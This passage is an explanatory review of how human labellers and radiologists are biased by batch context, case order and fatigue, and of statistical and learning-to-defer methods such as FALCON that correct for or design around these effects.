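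Those gains may not extend to a shuffled list of tweets, where one tweet's true label doesn't help predict the next one's and only the worker's carry-over links the labels. The model still assumes that workers err independently of each other, given the true labels and their own previous labels. It could therefore correct for a shared order if carry-over depends on the label the worker gave the previous text. It would miss the effect of anything else about that text, such as how extreme a tweet was. It would also miss fatigue, because a worker's table stays the same from the first text to the last.

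The larger table also needs more data. An annotator who labels 50 tweets, about 30% of them hateful, will see only four or five hateful tweets right after labelling another tweet hateful. The shortage is worse for a doctor reading scans. If 10% of the scans show disease and she is usually right, only about one scan in 100 shows disease and follows a diagnosis of disease. After 100 sessions of 20 scans, the clinic would have about 19 such scans to estimate how often she misses disease right after diagnosing it.

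## Choosing which items a reviewer sees together and in what order

A sequential confusion matrix corrects labels after reviewers give them. Whoever assigns the items can also act before labeling begins, by choosing which ones a reviewer sees together and in what order.

Suppose a batch contains four film reviews. Three are lukewarm, and 55% of workers who see one of these alone call it positive. A worker who sees the whole batch ranks the four reviews and calls the top two positive. The ranking rule from *Debiasing Crowdsourced Batches* gives each review a score, which here is the share of workers who would call it positive on its own. The probability that a review takes first place is proportional to its score, and second place is then drawn from the remaining reviews in the same way.

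If the fourth review is a rave with a score of 0.95, it comes first with probability 0.95 / 2.60 = 0.37 and second with probability 0.63 × 0.95 / 2.05 = 0.29. It therefore gets one of the two positive labels 66% of the time, leaving fewer for the other three reviews.

| Fourth review | Chance that the worker calls it positive | Chance for each lukewarm review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scathing (score 0.05) | 7% | 64% |
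| Lukewarm (0.55) | 50% | 50% |
| Rave (0.95) | 66% | 45% |

The lukewarm reviews are the same in every row, but most workers would call them positive when shown with the scathing review and negative when shown with the rave. Asking more workers to judge the same batch makes the majority label more certain but doesn't remove the effect of the other reviews.

### How neighbouring comments change a label

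Zhuang and Young (2015), in *Leveraging In-Batch Annotation Bias for Crowdsourced Active Learning*, looked for such effects in the labelling of LinkedIn comments. Crowd workers saw up to five comments on the same post at once and marked each as acceptable or inappropriate (for example, spam or profanity). The correct answers came from nine trained employees, who had labelled 2,835 comments.

The experiment placed the same comment in two batches with different neighbours and gave them to different workers. Workers were less likely to flag an acceptable comment by mistake when they saw it with others than alone. But they were more likely to miss an inappropriate comment if at least one of its neighbours was also inappropriate, and more likely to flag an acceptable comment if at least two of its neighbours were inappropriate.

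Zhuang and Young suggest that workers expect inappropriate comments to be rare and hesitate to flag several. That could explain the misses but not the false alarms, since a worker reluctant to flag many comments should flag fewer acceptable ones when worse ones are present. More than one kind of influence probably affected the workers' judgments.

Their model of the workers adds one term to an ordinary classifier. For a batch of comments x₁ to x₅, the probability of a set of answers y′ is proportional to

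exp( Σᵢ α·f(xᵢ, y′ᵢ) + βₙ ),

where f describes comment i and its answer, α is a list of weights, and n is the number of comments the worker flags. If β were the same for every n, the expression would split into one factor per comment and the answers would be independent. Suppose each of the five comments has an even chance of a flag. Independent answers would leave all five unflagged 3.1% of the time. Raising β by 1 for n = 0 and n = 5 increases that to 7.7%, and does the same for flagging all five.

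Zhuang and Young fitted the model to 6,121 sets of answers on 1,000 random batches. The fitted β was highest for flagging none or all of the comments in a batch. Zhuang and Young suspect that a worker who has seen four comments of one kind may label the fifth the same way without reading it carefully.

### An algorithm that picks whole batches

Zhuang and Young then used this model in active learning, where a program chooses which unlabelled items people should label so that a classifier improves quickly. The labels serve as training data here, not as the final decisions they are in outsourcing, but the program still has to predict how well people will label the items it sends them.

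For each possible batch and each set of answers the workers might give, the algorithm multiplies the probability of those answers under the worker model by the improvement they would bring. It measures improvement by how well the retrained classifier fits the labelled comments and how certain its predictions are for the rest. A 50% chance of a 6-point improvement scores 3, which is higher than the score of 2 for a 20% chance of a 10-point improvement. The algorithm ranks each batch by its highest-scoring set of answers, because averaging over all sets would take too long.

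1. Train the classifier on the comments labelled so far.
2. For each post with more than five unlabelled comments, search for the best batch of five. Checking every combination is impractical, so the search lets comments be partly in the batch, improves these fractions step by step, and then keeps the comments with the largest ones.
3. Rank the batches from all posts and send the top 50 to the crowd.
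4. Have at least five workers judge each batch, and take the majority label for each comment.
5. Add the new labels to the training data and start again.

The experiment began with 30 labelled comments and a pool of about 7,000 others, and ran for 20 rounds. It compared the algorithm with three others. The first chose comments at random, and the second chose the comments the classifier was least certain about. The third used the same measure of improvement but ignored the probability of the workers' answers. The table shows each classifier's average performance over the 20 rounds on 1,372 comments that employees had labelled.

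| Method | AUC | Inappropriate comments found at 90% precision | Found at 95% precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 97.7% | 43.5% | 11.5% |
| Least certain | 97.9% | 48.2% | 29.7% |
| Improvement only | 97.8% | 52.2% | 37.5% |
| Improvement and worker model | 98.2% | 56.1% | 52.0% |

AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a random inappropriate comment a higher score than a random acceptable one. At 95% precision, 95% of the comments it flags are inappropriate. The last two rows differ only in the worker model, which added 14 percentage points at 95% precision, 4 at 90%, and almost nothing to AUC. The largest gain is also the least reliable, because a few acceptable comments with very high scores can greatly change how many inappropriate comments a classifier finds at 95% precision.

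According to Zhuang and Young, the algorithm tends to build batches in which the workers' bias favors the label the classifier predicts. One batch it chose contained five comments asking readers to check the writer's profile, and the workers correctly flagged them all. When one of these comments appeared in a random batch, the workers did not flag it.

This helps when the classifier is right, but when it's wrong about a whole batch, the same bias makes the workers more likely to confirm the mistake. That would defeat the purpose for a clinic that outsources scans because the classifier may be wrong about them.

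### Correcting labels from random batches

In *Debiasing Crowdsourced Batches*, Zhuang, Parameswaran, Roth and Han take the opposite approach, leaving the batches random and correcting the labels afterwards. In their model, a worker judges each item on its own with probability λ. Otherwise the worker ranks the batch, as in the film example, and labels the top τ items positive. The number τ varies by batch and reflects how many positive items the worker expects.

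The method first learns λ and the probability of each τ from batches with known answers, such as the test questions that crowdsourcing platforms use to screen workers. To do this, it alternates between estimating which batches the workers judged by comparison and updating λ and the probabilities. It then looks for the item scores that make all the workers' answers most probable, and labels an item positive if its score is above 0.5. If 45% of workers who judge by comparison call a lukewarm film review positive when it appears next to a rave, the review would score about 0.55, so its corrected label would be positive.

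On the LinkedIn comments, λ was 0.79. In the remaining 21% of cases, workers flagged no comments over 60% of the time and a single comment about 25% of the time. The researchers trained the model on 1,099 batches and tested it on 651 comments, which appeared in another 5,267 batches.

| Method | Accuracy | Inappropriate comments found | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 95.6% | 79.6% | 93.8% |
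| Vote with a tuned threshold | 96.2% | 85.0% | 92.3% |
| Ranking only | 94.6% | 83.2% | 85.5% |
| Two-mode worker model | 96.8% | 87.6% | 93.4% |

At these percentages, the majority vote got 29 labels wrong, the tuned threshold 25 and the worker model 21. About half of the worker model's benefit over a plain vote may therefore come from a simple change, such as flagging a comment even when fewer than half of the workers object to it. The worker model has a clearer advantage when known answers are scarce. With only 100 training batches, the tuned threshold's accuracy fell to 89%, while the worker model's stayed at about 96%.

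If workers expect few positive items, they flag too few in every batch, so assigning items to batches at random doesn't cancel the bias. In artificial data with this kind of bias, the majority vote got worse as each item appeared in more batches.

Comparing items can help reviewers. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) cites evidence that relative scales work better than absolute ones for judging job performance and attitudes. Comparison causes problems when a worker turns a ranking into yes-or-no labels by guessing how many should be yes. If every worker always labelled two of four reviews positive, a batch of four good reviews would get the same number of positive labels as a batch of four bad ones, and no correction to the labels could reveal which batch was good.

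Choosing better batches can prevent that loss. It also helps when one person judges each case and someone acts on the answer immediately, as with the doctor's scans. But it requires a correct model of the reviewer before the work begins, because nobody can change a batch after people have answered it. If a later correction turns out to rest on a poor model, someone can redo it with a better one.

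The models in the two 2015 papers suggest opposite batches for the same task, so choosing batches this way could easily go wrong. In the first model, workers tend to flag all the comments in a batch or none, so five inappropriate comments should go together. The second implies that inappropriate comments should be spread across batches, because workers who compare comments seldom flag more than one. *Debiasing Crowdsourced Batches* leaves batch design to future work, and neither paper compares correcting the bias afterwards with designing batches to reduce it. Zhuang and Young caution that the bias they found may be specific to their task.

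### Ordering cases for an anchored reviewer

In *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022) studied anchoring, in which people who judge cases one after another use an earlier judgment as the reference point for the next. They used records of 26,174 decisions by 117 reviewers on applicants to a graduate programme at a large American university. They treated the admissions committee's final decision as correct, although the committee relied partly on the reviewers' ratings.

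They first trained an SVM to predict the committee's decision from 305 facts about the applicant, such as grades. It agreed with the committee 98% of the time and had no information about the order of the files. The longer it had been since a reviewer last accepted someone, the less the SVM's prediction supported the reviewer's decision. Echterhoff and colleagues took this as a sign of anchoring and set the probability that a reviewer is anchored at

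1 − λe^(−λx),

where x is the number of decisions since the last acceptance and λ is a constant fitted to the data (unrelated to the λ in the worker model). If λ were 0.8, the probability would be 20% right after an acceptance and 84% after two rejections.

They used this formula to correct the admissions records after the fact. A random draw with this probability determines whether to treat the reviewer as anchored. If the reviewer is treated as anchored and the SVM would accept the applicant, the rule changes a rejection to an acceptance. Agreement with the committee rose by about 2 percentage points.

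This is weak evidence of anchoring. The SVM's predictions matched the committee's decisions more often than the reviewers' did, so replacing some of the reviewers' rejections with those predictions would probably raise agreement even if no reviewer was anchored. A better test would also replace the same number of randomly chosen rejections. The printed rule also cannot reverse an acceptance, although the stated worry was that reviewers accept weak applicants after many rejections.

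The method for choosing the next case uses a more detailed estimate of the reviewer's state:

1. A neural network that keeps a running summary of a sequence reads the reviewer's past decisions and the SVM's predictions. It learns to predict the reviewer's next decision.
2. The numbers in that summary serve as the estimate of how anchored the reviewer is.
3. A second program picks the next case from those the reviewer hasn't seen. It learns by trial and error, with a higher reward when the numbers in the summary are lower.
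4. The reviewer decides, and the process repeats.

Step 2 is the weakest step. The first network learns only to predict decisions, so its summary may reflect a reviewer's tastes or general strictness as much as anchoring.

Echterhoff and colleagues thought it ethically questionable to experiment on live admissions, so they tested the ordering on crowd workers. Ninety people read product reviews and said whether the products interested them. An answer counted as correct if it matched the review author's rating.

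| Order | Correct on negative reviews | Correct on positive reviews | Correlation with time since last yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 81% | 58% | −0.22 |
| Alternating strong and weak | 84% | 74% | −0.20 |
| Learned, first version | 89% | 76% | −0.19 |
| Learned, second version | 89% | 71% | −0.15 |

Overall, the learned orders raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and simple alternation raised it by 3. The 3,570 decisions came from only 145 sequences. If the sequences were divided evenly among the four orders, and two decisions from the same sequence had a correlation of 0.1, the 7-point gain would be about twice its standard error and the 3-point gain would be less than its standard error. The task is also a poor substitute for admissions, since a person who isn't interested in a well-reviewed book hasn't made a mistake.

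The last column gives the correlation between the current decision and the number of decisions since the last yes, which Echterhoff and colleagues use as their measure of bias. It is harder to interpret because differences between reviewers can also produce such a correlation, just as strict and lenient asylum judges can create false carry-over. Suppose one reviewer says yes to 10% of cases and another to 50%, and both ignore earlier cases. Over long sequences of equal length, their pooled correlation is also −0.22.

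### Whether reordering steers the reviewer

Echterhoff and colleagues argue that their method adds no risk compared with an arbitrary order. The method doesn't change the information about a case or show anything extra, and the reviewer still makes every decision.

The reported 7-point rise in agreement is itself a reason for doubt, because it means the new order is changing people's decisions. The same technique could serve another goal. For example, a university that wanted fewer admissions could reward the program for rejections. In the film example, replacing the scathing review with a rave lowers each lukewarm review's chances by about 20 percentage points, even though the lukewarm reviews are unchanged.

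A random order also affects decisions, but it gives every applicant the same chance of a good position. To alternate strong and weak applicants, a program must first rate them, so its rating of an applicant would help determine the conditions in which the reviewer reads that applicant's file. With the learned orders, an applicant couldn't find out the rule, because, as Echterhoff and colleagues acknowledge, it is difficult to tell what strategy their programs use.

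One alternative is to keep the order and show reviewers their own inconsistencies. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *BiasEye*, had 20 people score 40 applications to a master's programme. Half saw a panel of statistics about all the applicants as they worked. Afterwards, everyone could train a model on the scores they trusted and see where its predictions differed from their other scores. Most left out the first five to ten applicants when training the model, because they thought their standards had been too strict or too lenient at the start.

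People with the panel revised more scores in the first stage and fewer in the second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these people had already fixed most inconsistencies, but there were no correct answers to check whether the revisions were improvements. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) uses estimates of mood and fatigue to choose the annotator instead of the order of items, and tests this only on simulated annotators.

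A fixed rule can also balance the order. For four cases, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB put each case once in every position and once directly after every other case. Assigning the letters to applicants by lot treats them evenly, and nobody has to predict who is strong. However, each case needs four readings.

*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) compared balanced and random orders for language models that accept or reject research proposals. These models also showed negative carry-over. One accepted 73.0% of proposals after a rejection and 66.6% after an acceptance. In simulations of picking the best of six items by average rating, based on two of the models, balancing the order raised the success rate by 1 to 3 percentage points for one model and not at all for the other. Balancing made little difference when the analysis already adjusted for position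 and the previous answer, so with enough data, a random order and a good statistical model may do as well.

### Keeping some sessions in random order

A chosen order also makes it harder to check whether the method works because, as with the parole hearings, a pattern in the cases can look like carry-over. If a clinic alternates diseased and healthy scans, a doctor who reads every one correctly will have a β₁ of −1.

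In *AMEL* (2026), language models answered 21 yes-or-no items in one conversation, with the clear yes items first and the clear no items last. The share of no answers rose from 7% at the start to 100% by the fourteenth item, which *AMEL* interprets as drift caused by the models' earlier answers. But a judge unaffected by its earlier answers would also have moved from yes to no, because the items did. When the items were interleaved, the answers showed no trend, though they leaned towards no overall.

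A clinic that reorders scans could still show them in random order in a fifth of its sessions, chosen at random. Those sessions would give a fair estimate of carry-over, and the clinic could compare their error rate with that of the other sessions to see whether the chosen order helps. If reordering cut the doctor's error rate from 13% to 10%, including the random sessions would bring the average to 10.6%.

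## Deferring to a reviewer who tires with each case

If a doctor tires as she reads scans, the number of scans matters as well as their order. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) designed FALCON for this situation in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Cases arrive one at a time, a trained classifier can answer each one, and FALCON learns when to defer to a person whose accuracy depends on how much work she has already done.

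### A curve for warm-up and fatigue

Let n be the number of cases the person has judged in the session, counting the current one, and A(n) her chance of being right on it. Up to case n₁ she is warming up:

A(n) = a₀ + (a₁ − a₀) · (n/n₁)².

After that she tires:

A(n) = a₂ + (a₁ − a₂) / (1 + e^(k(n − n₂))).

The reviewer's accuracy climbs from a₀ to a peak of a₁, then falls towards a floor of a₂. The fall is steepest around case n₂, and k controls how sudden it is. Zhang and colleagues base the shape on psychological research into skill learning and mental workload.

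In one of their example curves, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and has a floor of 70%, with k = 0.1. If 100 cases arrive in the session, n₁ is 5 and n₂ is 37.5. Her accuracy at three workloads is then:

- third case: 0.9 + 0.1 × (3/5)² = 93.6%
- twentieth case: 0.7 + 0.3 / (1 + e^(−1.75)) = 95.6%
- sixtieth case: 0.7 + 0.3 / (1 + e^(2.25)) = 72.9%

The two formulas differ slightly at the fifth case, where the first gives 100% and the second 98.9%. The gap is wider for some of the other curves in the experiments, and on one extreme curve accuracy drops from 100% on the tenth case to 87% on the eleventh.

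When the simulated person is wrong, she picks one of the wrong labels at random. She is equally accurate on easy and hard images, so her expected error depends on the workload n but not on the case. The usual assumption is the reverse, that c(x, y) depends only on the case.

### The future cost of deferring a case

In an invented example, a doctor is right on 95% of scans when fresh and 75% after reading one. Two scans arrive, and the classifier has a 90% chance of being right on the first and a 60% chance on the second.

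The case-by-case rule sends her the first scan, because her accuracy on it is 95% and the classifier's is 90%. It also sends her the second, because even when tired she is 75% accurate and the classifier is 60% accurate. The expected number of right answers is 0.95 + 0.75 = 1.70. If the classifier keeps the first scan, she is still fresh for the second, and the expected number is 0.90 + 0.95 = 1.85. Deferring the first scan gains 0.05 expected right answers on that scan but loses 0.20 on the second.

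In practice the clinic doesn't know what the second scan will be when the first arrives. Suppose it is equally likely to be the hard one above or an easy one that the classifier has a 97% chance of getting right. The easy one would stay with the classifier whether or not the doctor was fresh. The expected number of correct readings is then 0.90 + (0.95 + 0.97)/2 = 1.86 if the classifier keeps the first scan, and 0.95 + (0.75 + 0.97)/2 = 1.81 if the doctor reads it. The expected loss on the second scan from deferring the first has halved to 0.10, but it is still larger than the gain of 0.05 on the first.

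In a longer session, the benefit of deferring one more scan depends on the doctor's accuracy at the end of the session. Suppose the doctor in the earlier example is due to read 40 scans, and the system could give her an extra one as her twentieth. She would be right on it 95.6% of the time, but every later scan would move one place down the curve, and the session would end with a forty-first scan at 82.4%. The extra scan would therefore add only 0.824 right answers on average, so the system should leave it to the classifier if the classifier's chance of being right is above 82.4%. A clinic with several doctors could also split the scans so that nobody reads that many.

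During warm-up, reading a scan makes the doctor more accurate on later ones. If she would otherwise read only two scans, adding one before them yields 0.936 more correct answers on average, although she reads that first scan with 90.4% accuracy.

### Deferral as a constrained decision process

A Markov decision process is a model of a series of choices in which each choice can affect the situations that follow. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each action, and a rule for how one state leads to the next. The state must contain everything about the past that affects the future, so FALCON adds a counter:

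- **State:** the current image and the number of cases the person has judged so far.
- **Actions:** let the classifier answer, or defer to the person.
- **Next state:** a new image arrives. The counter rises by one after a deferral and otherwise stays where it is.
- **Reward:** 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

A constrained Markov decision process also has a cost, whose total must stay within set limits. In FALCON, each deferral has a cost of 1, and the limits apply to the share of cases deferred. For a coverage of about 40%, Zhang and colleagues require the system to defer between 55% and 65% of cases.

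FALCON learns by trial and error in simulated sessions. A neural network takes in the image and the counter, keeps a memory of the session, and outputs a probability of deferring. It also estimates the reward and cost still to come. Training makes an action more likely if the rest of the session went better than the network predicted, so a deferral that leads to mistakes 30 cases later gets less credit than one that doesn't. Training also limits how much the policy can change in one update.

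The limits enter through penalties. Training maximises

expected reward − λᵤ · (deferrals above the upper limit) − λₗ · (deferrals below the lower limit).

The multipliers λᵤ and λₗ start close to zero. If the policy defers 75% of cases when the upper limit is 65%, λᵤ rises after each round of sessions until the penalty outweighs the benefit of deferring so often. It falls again once the policy is below the limit. λₗ does the same for a policy that defers too little. In effect, training adjusts a penalty per deferral. If the penalty settles at 0.05 right answers, the policy defers a case only when doing so adds more than that, after subtracting the expected loss on later cases.

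Zhang and colleagues discount rewards by 1% per case, so a right answer 100 cases ahead counts only 37% as much as one now. Over a long session, the network may therefore give too little weight to the fatigue that early deferrals cause.

### Results with simulated people

The experiments use four sets of images. Each session draws a new fatigue curve at random from the range for its dataset.

| Dataset | Images | Cases per session | Test sessions | Peak accuracy of the person | Lowest accuracy |
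| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cifar100 | Photographs in 100 classes | 200 | 50 | 80–100% | 40–50% |
| Flickr10K | Photographs labelled with one of 8 emotions | 100 | 20 | 80–100% | 30–40% |
| Chaoyang | Colon tissue in 4 classes | 100 | 20 | 90–100% | 60–70% |
| MiceBone | Microscope images of collagen fibres in 3 classes | 100 | 20 | 90–100% | 60–70% |

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four methods that ignore workload. The one-stage method, from Mozannar and Sontag, trains the classifier and the rejector together. The two-stage method, from Madras and colleagues (2018), models them separately. L2D-Pop and EA-L2D estimate an unfamiliar expert's skill from a small sample of that expert's labels.

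The measure is the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which is the whole system's accuracy averaged over all coverage levels from 0% to 100%.

| Method | Cifar100 | Flickr10K | Chaoyang | MiceBone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-stage | 70.9 | 63.1 | 83.2 | 84.6 |
| Two-stage | 70.5 | 61.8 | 83.2 | 84.6 |
| L2D-Pop | 71.0 | 62.7 | 82.7 | 84.0 |
| EA-L2D | 66.3 | 63.3 | 82.4 | 84.6 |
| FALCON | 74.0 | 64.4 | 84.1 | 86.1 |

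FALCON beat the best alternative by 3.0 points on Cifar100 and by 0.9 to 1.5 points on the other datasets. Zhang and colleagues also tested the systems on Cifar100 with three particular fatigue patterns, without retraining them:

| Accuracy of the person | One-stage | Two-stage | FALCON |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays above 80% | 77.3 | 75.2 | 79.7 |
| Peaks around the fortieth case, then declines gradually | 70.8 | 71.6 | 76.2 |
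| Falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases | 63.9 | 67.5 | 71.7 |

Retraining FALCON for each pattern changed its scores by less than a point. When the person stayed above 80% accuracy, sharing the work with the classifier was not clearly better than using the person alone, because the classifier was right on only 65% of the images. In the other two tests, sharing the work was better than using either one alone.

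### Whether the counter explains the gains

These gains may not come from tracking fatigue. The simulated person's accuracy depends only on how many cases she has already judged, so if she judges any n images, her expected number of right answers is A(1) + A(2) + … + A(n). At a given coverage, the best policy therefore defers the images on which the classifier is most likely to be wrong, and it can find them without a counter. The counter helps a system choose how many cases to defer, but the comparison holds that number equal.

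The tests on the three fatigue patterns partly support this argument. Neither FALCON nor the two-stage method receives any information about the reviewer's fatigue curve, so each should defer the same images in all three tests, and the gap between them should stay the same. It nearly did, at 4.5, 4.6 and 4.2 points. But FALCON's lead over the one-stage method grew from 2.5 points to 7.8 as fatigue became more severe. That could happen if the one-stage method deferred many cases in some sessions and few in others, because the reviewer's accuracy would fall much further in the heavy sessions. The sessions would have to differ a lot, though, which would be surprising with shuffled images.

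Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to the decision process because adding the same kind of memory to the one-stage method did not produce them. The memory helped that method at high coverage but hurt it at low coverage, and FALCON beat it with or without the memory. However, FALCON also learns differently from the one-stage method, so training FALCON without its counter would be a clearer test.

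A penalty that depends only on the number of scans is also much easier to handle than the pair terms in the example of interfering scans. If the clinic has all the scans at the start and knows the doctor's curve, it can rank them by the classifier's chance of error. It then gives her scans from the top of the list and stops when she is past her warm-up and the classifier would do better on the next one. FALCON's approach is more useful when scans arrive one by one and nobody knows what is coming.

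### What the simulation leaves out

Once the curve and the workload are fixed, the simulated person's errors are independent, because the program draws each answer separately. But the curve varies between sessions, so several early mistakes would suggest a bad curve, just as they suggested a bad session for the doctor in the earlier example. FALCON doesn't use this information. Mou and colleagues base deferral on the person's recent record, so their method can follow changes in accuracy whatever the cause.

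The counter also rises by one for every case, easy or hard, so a system that defers mostly hard cases could tire a real doctor faster than the curve predicts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to let the effect vary with the case. They also assume that the doctor doesn't recover within a session, so in FALCON's model, spacing out her scans or giving her a break has no benefit.

One test used a performance curve based on real radiologists. Cowley and Gale (1997), in *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance*, analysed results from a British self-assessment scheme and found that performance fell after 70 or 80 minutes. Zhang and colleagues drew on this work for a curve in which the share of cases that radiologists correctly recalled for further tests fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. They applied the curve to simulated answers about the Chaoyang images,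 and FALCON again did best.

The simulation may misrepresent what happened to those radiologists. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reports that Cowley and Gale's readers tended to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms as the session went on. The simulated person instead becomes less accurate on every kind of image.

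### Workload and error among radiologists

Busy shifts seem to produce more errors. *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) examined seven years of brain and spine scans at an American hospital. There were 1.34 errors per 1,000 scans in shifts of 11 to 19 scans and 3.03 in shifts of 67 to 90. The rate was lower in even busier shifts, but there were few of those.

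These figures describe whole shifts, so they can't show whether errors became more common towards the end. A radiologist with 80 scans to read may hurry from the first one. Ivanovic and colleagues estimated an intraclass correlation of only 0.001 between scans read by the same radiologist. That estimate groups scans by radiologist, not by shift, so a radiologist could still read more accurately on some shifts than on others.

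*Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* provides weaker evidence of fatigue than it appears to. Among 2.9 million examinations, shifts with a major error averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts. But longer shifts give more opportunities for a mistake. The standard deviation of shift volume was 60, so if every examination carried the same small risk, shifts with an error would average about (68² + 60²)/68 = 121 examinations. The difference in volume is therefore no evidence that the risk per examination rises. Errors also peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours of a shift, which fits fatigue better, although error counts depend on how many examinations radiologists read in each hour.

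Breast screening data that include each case's position in the reading session show a different pattern. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 specialists reading mammograms from more than a million women in England. Between the start of a session and the 200th woman, the share recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. The cancer detection rate did not change significantly.

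In one arm of the trial that supplied the data, two specialists read the same women's mammograms in opposite orders. Both recalled fewer women as they went on, so easier cases late in the session can't explain the fall. Cancer detection didn't change, so the fall in recalls means about 1.4 fewer errors per 100 women. By FALCON's measure, these specialists' accuracy rose for 200 cases and never declined. Recalls rose again after breaks, and more so after longer ones, which partly undid the improvement.

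Backmann, Larsen and colleagues studied 2.9 million readings in Norway for *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (2021) and found that both correct and false alarms became rarer later in a batch. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2024) report that over the first 100 cases, radiologists found 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 women and raised 10 fewer false alarms. Their performance got worse if a missed cancer is more than 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and otherwise it improved. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that readers in both countries gradually demand stronger evidence before recalling a woman, which changes the balance between the two errors without necessarily reducing skill.

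Laboratory studies have found larger declines. In the 2014 re-analysis by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, the share of abnormal cases that readers caught fell by 8 percentage points over 100 chest X-rays and by 41 points over 100 CT scans. Shorter sessions of 27 or 50 mammograms showed no significant decline. The CT images scrolled at a fixed speed, while the English specialists set their own pace and chose their own breaks, which may explain some of the difference. The number of cases may also matter more for some kinds of image. In *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, readers' overall accuracy tended to worsen when a batch contained more than 50 scans.

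Two studies of emergency scans found no rise in errors late in the shift. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) compared 993 overnight reports with later reviews by senior radiologists and found no significant difference between hours of the night. But each hour had at most 135 scans, so the study could easily have missed a moderate rise.

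The other study, *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), examined 8,338 emergency reports from a hospital in Shanghai and found a fall in corrections. Senior radiologists corrected 28.9% of reports from the early part of day shifts and 22.2% from the later part, while the workload fell from about 30 reports an hour to 24. At night, corrections fell from 22.9% to 19.0% as the workload dropped from 30 reports an hour to 10. The pace of work may therefore matter more than the number of cases already judged, but FALCON's counter rises by one for each scan, however quickly the doctor reads them.

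## Tracking a reviewer whose accuracy changes over time

A doctor's accuracy can also change for reasons largely unrelated to how many scans she has read, such as the time of day. In *Impact of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (2020), Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues analysed test readings by 197 radiologists at workshops, where a third of the cases showed cancer. The table gives their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly called healthy.

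| Time of reading | Specificity |
| --- | --- |
| 8 to 10 am | 82.7% |
| 10 am to noon | 71.7% |
| 2 to 4 pm | 81.4% |
| 4 to 6 pm | 74.0% |

Time of day had no significant effect on the share of lesions the radiologists found. The mid-afternoon recovery doesn't fit FALCON's curve, which never rises again after its peak. But the analysis seems to compare different radiologists at different hours, so part of the pattern may reflect who read when, even after adjusting for experience.

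In routine screening the differences are much smaller. *Time of day and mammographic reader performance* covers about 2.9 million readings, of which 4.4% were false alarms. The rate was only 4.5% at the worst times, before lunch and in the early afternoon. Over the day, radiologists became slightly less likely both to detect a cancer and to raise a false alarm. In an American study, by contrast, the odds that a radiologist would recall a patient rose with every hour, according to RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs*. The Hospitalist reports that the study covered 97,671 mammograms and 18 radiologists.

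Such inconsistent evidence makes it hard to choose one curve in advance for every reviewer. Mou and colleagues therefore designed a method that learns the curve's shape from data.

### A deferral rule that depends on time

Let t be the position of a case in the sequence, such as the twelfth scan of the day. The expert's chance of being right may now depend on t, and the case-by-case rule becomes: defer if

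Pₜ(mₜ = y | x) ≥ max over labels k of P(y = k | x).

Only the left side changes with time, because Mou and colleagues assume that the relation between scans and diagnoses stays the same. The position t is counted over all cases, including those the classifier decides, so unlike in FALCON, the system's deferrals don't tire the expert.

Suppose the classifier has an 88% chance of being right on each scan, and the doctor has a 93% chance in the first half of the day and 84% in the second. Her average is 88.5%, so a system that ignores time gives her every scan and gets 88.5% right. The new rule gives her only the scans from the first half, which raises the system's accuracy to 90.5%. If her accuracy fell from 99% to 90% instead, both systems would give her every scan. Tracking her accuracy helps only if it is above the classifier's on some scans and below it on others.

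### Two ways to learn the rule

Mou and colleagues start from the training method of Mozannar and Sontag. For each case, a neural network produces one score per label and one for deferring to an expert. Training raises the score of the true label, and also raises the deferral score whenever the expert was right. With enough data and a flexible enough network, each label's score becomes proportional to that label's probability, and the deferral score becomes proportional, by the same factor, to the expert's chance of being right. If two labels have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the expert is right with probability 0.8, the three scores approach 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44. The deferral score is the highest, so the case goes to the expert.

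The simpler version has a single classifier and multiple deferral heads, one for each time step. A deferral head is the part of the network that produces the deferral score. Sequences of 50 images therefore require 50 heads. The thirtieth head learns how accurate the expert usually is on the thirtieth image, but it receives no information about how the expert is doing today. The model also has no head for a fifty-first image.

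The other version uses a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the sequence from one case to the next:

1. The network converts the new image into a list of numbers.
2. It combines them with its summary of the sequence so far and with a record of whether the expert's last observed answer was right.
3. It produces the deferral score and updates the summary.

During training, the network receives the expert's true record at every step. After deployment, the system can check the expert only on deferred cases, so the record keeps its last value until the next deferral. If the doctor misread the last scan she received and the classifier then decides the next 15 itself, the record is still "wrong" after all 15.

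### When the system stops asking

Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers cannot detect when the expert recovers. Suppose a doctor is normally right on 95% of scans but only on 70% during a lapse, and the classifier is right on 88%. The system correctly stops deferring during the lapse. If she then recovers, it has no new answers from her to show this, and its accuracy on the scans it keeps is 7 percentage points lower than hers would be. A learned time pattern can help, for example if her lapses usually end after lunch, but not with a lapse at an unusual time.

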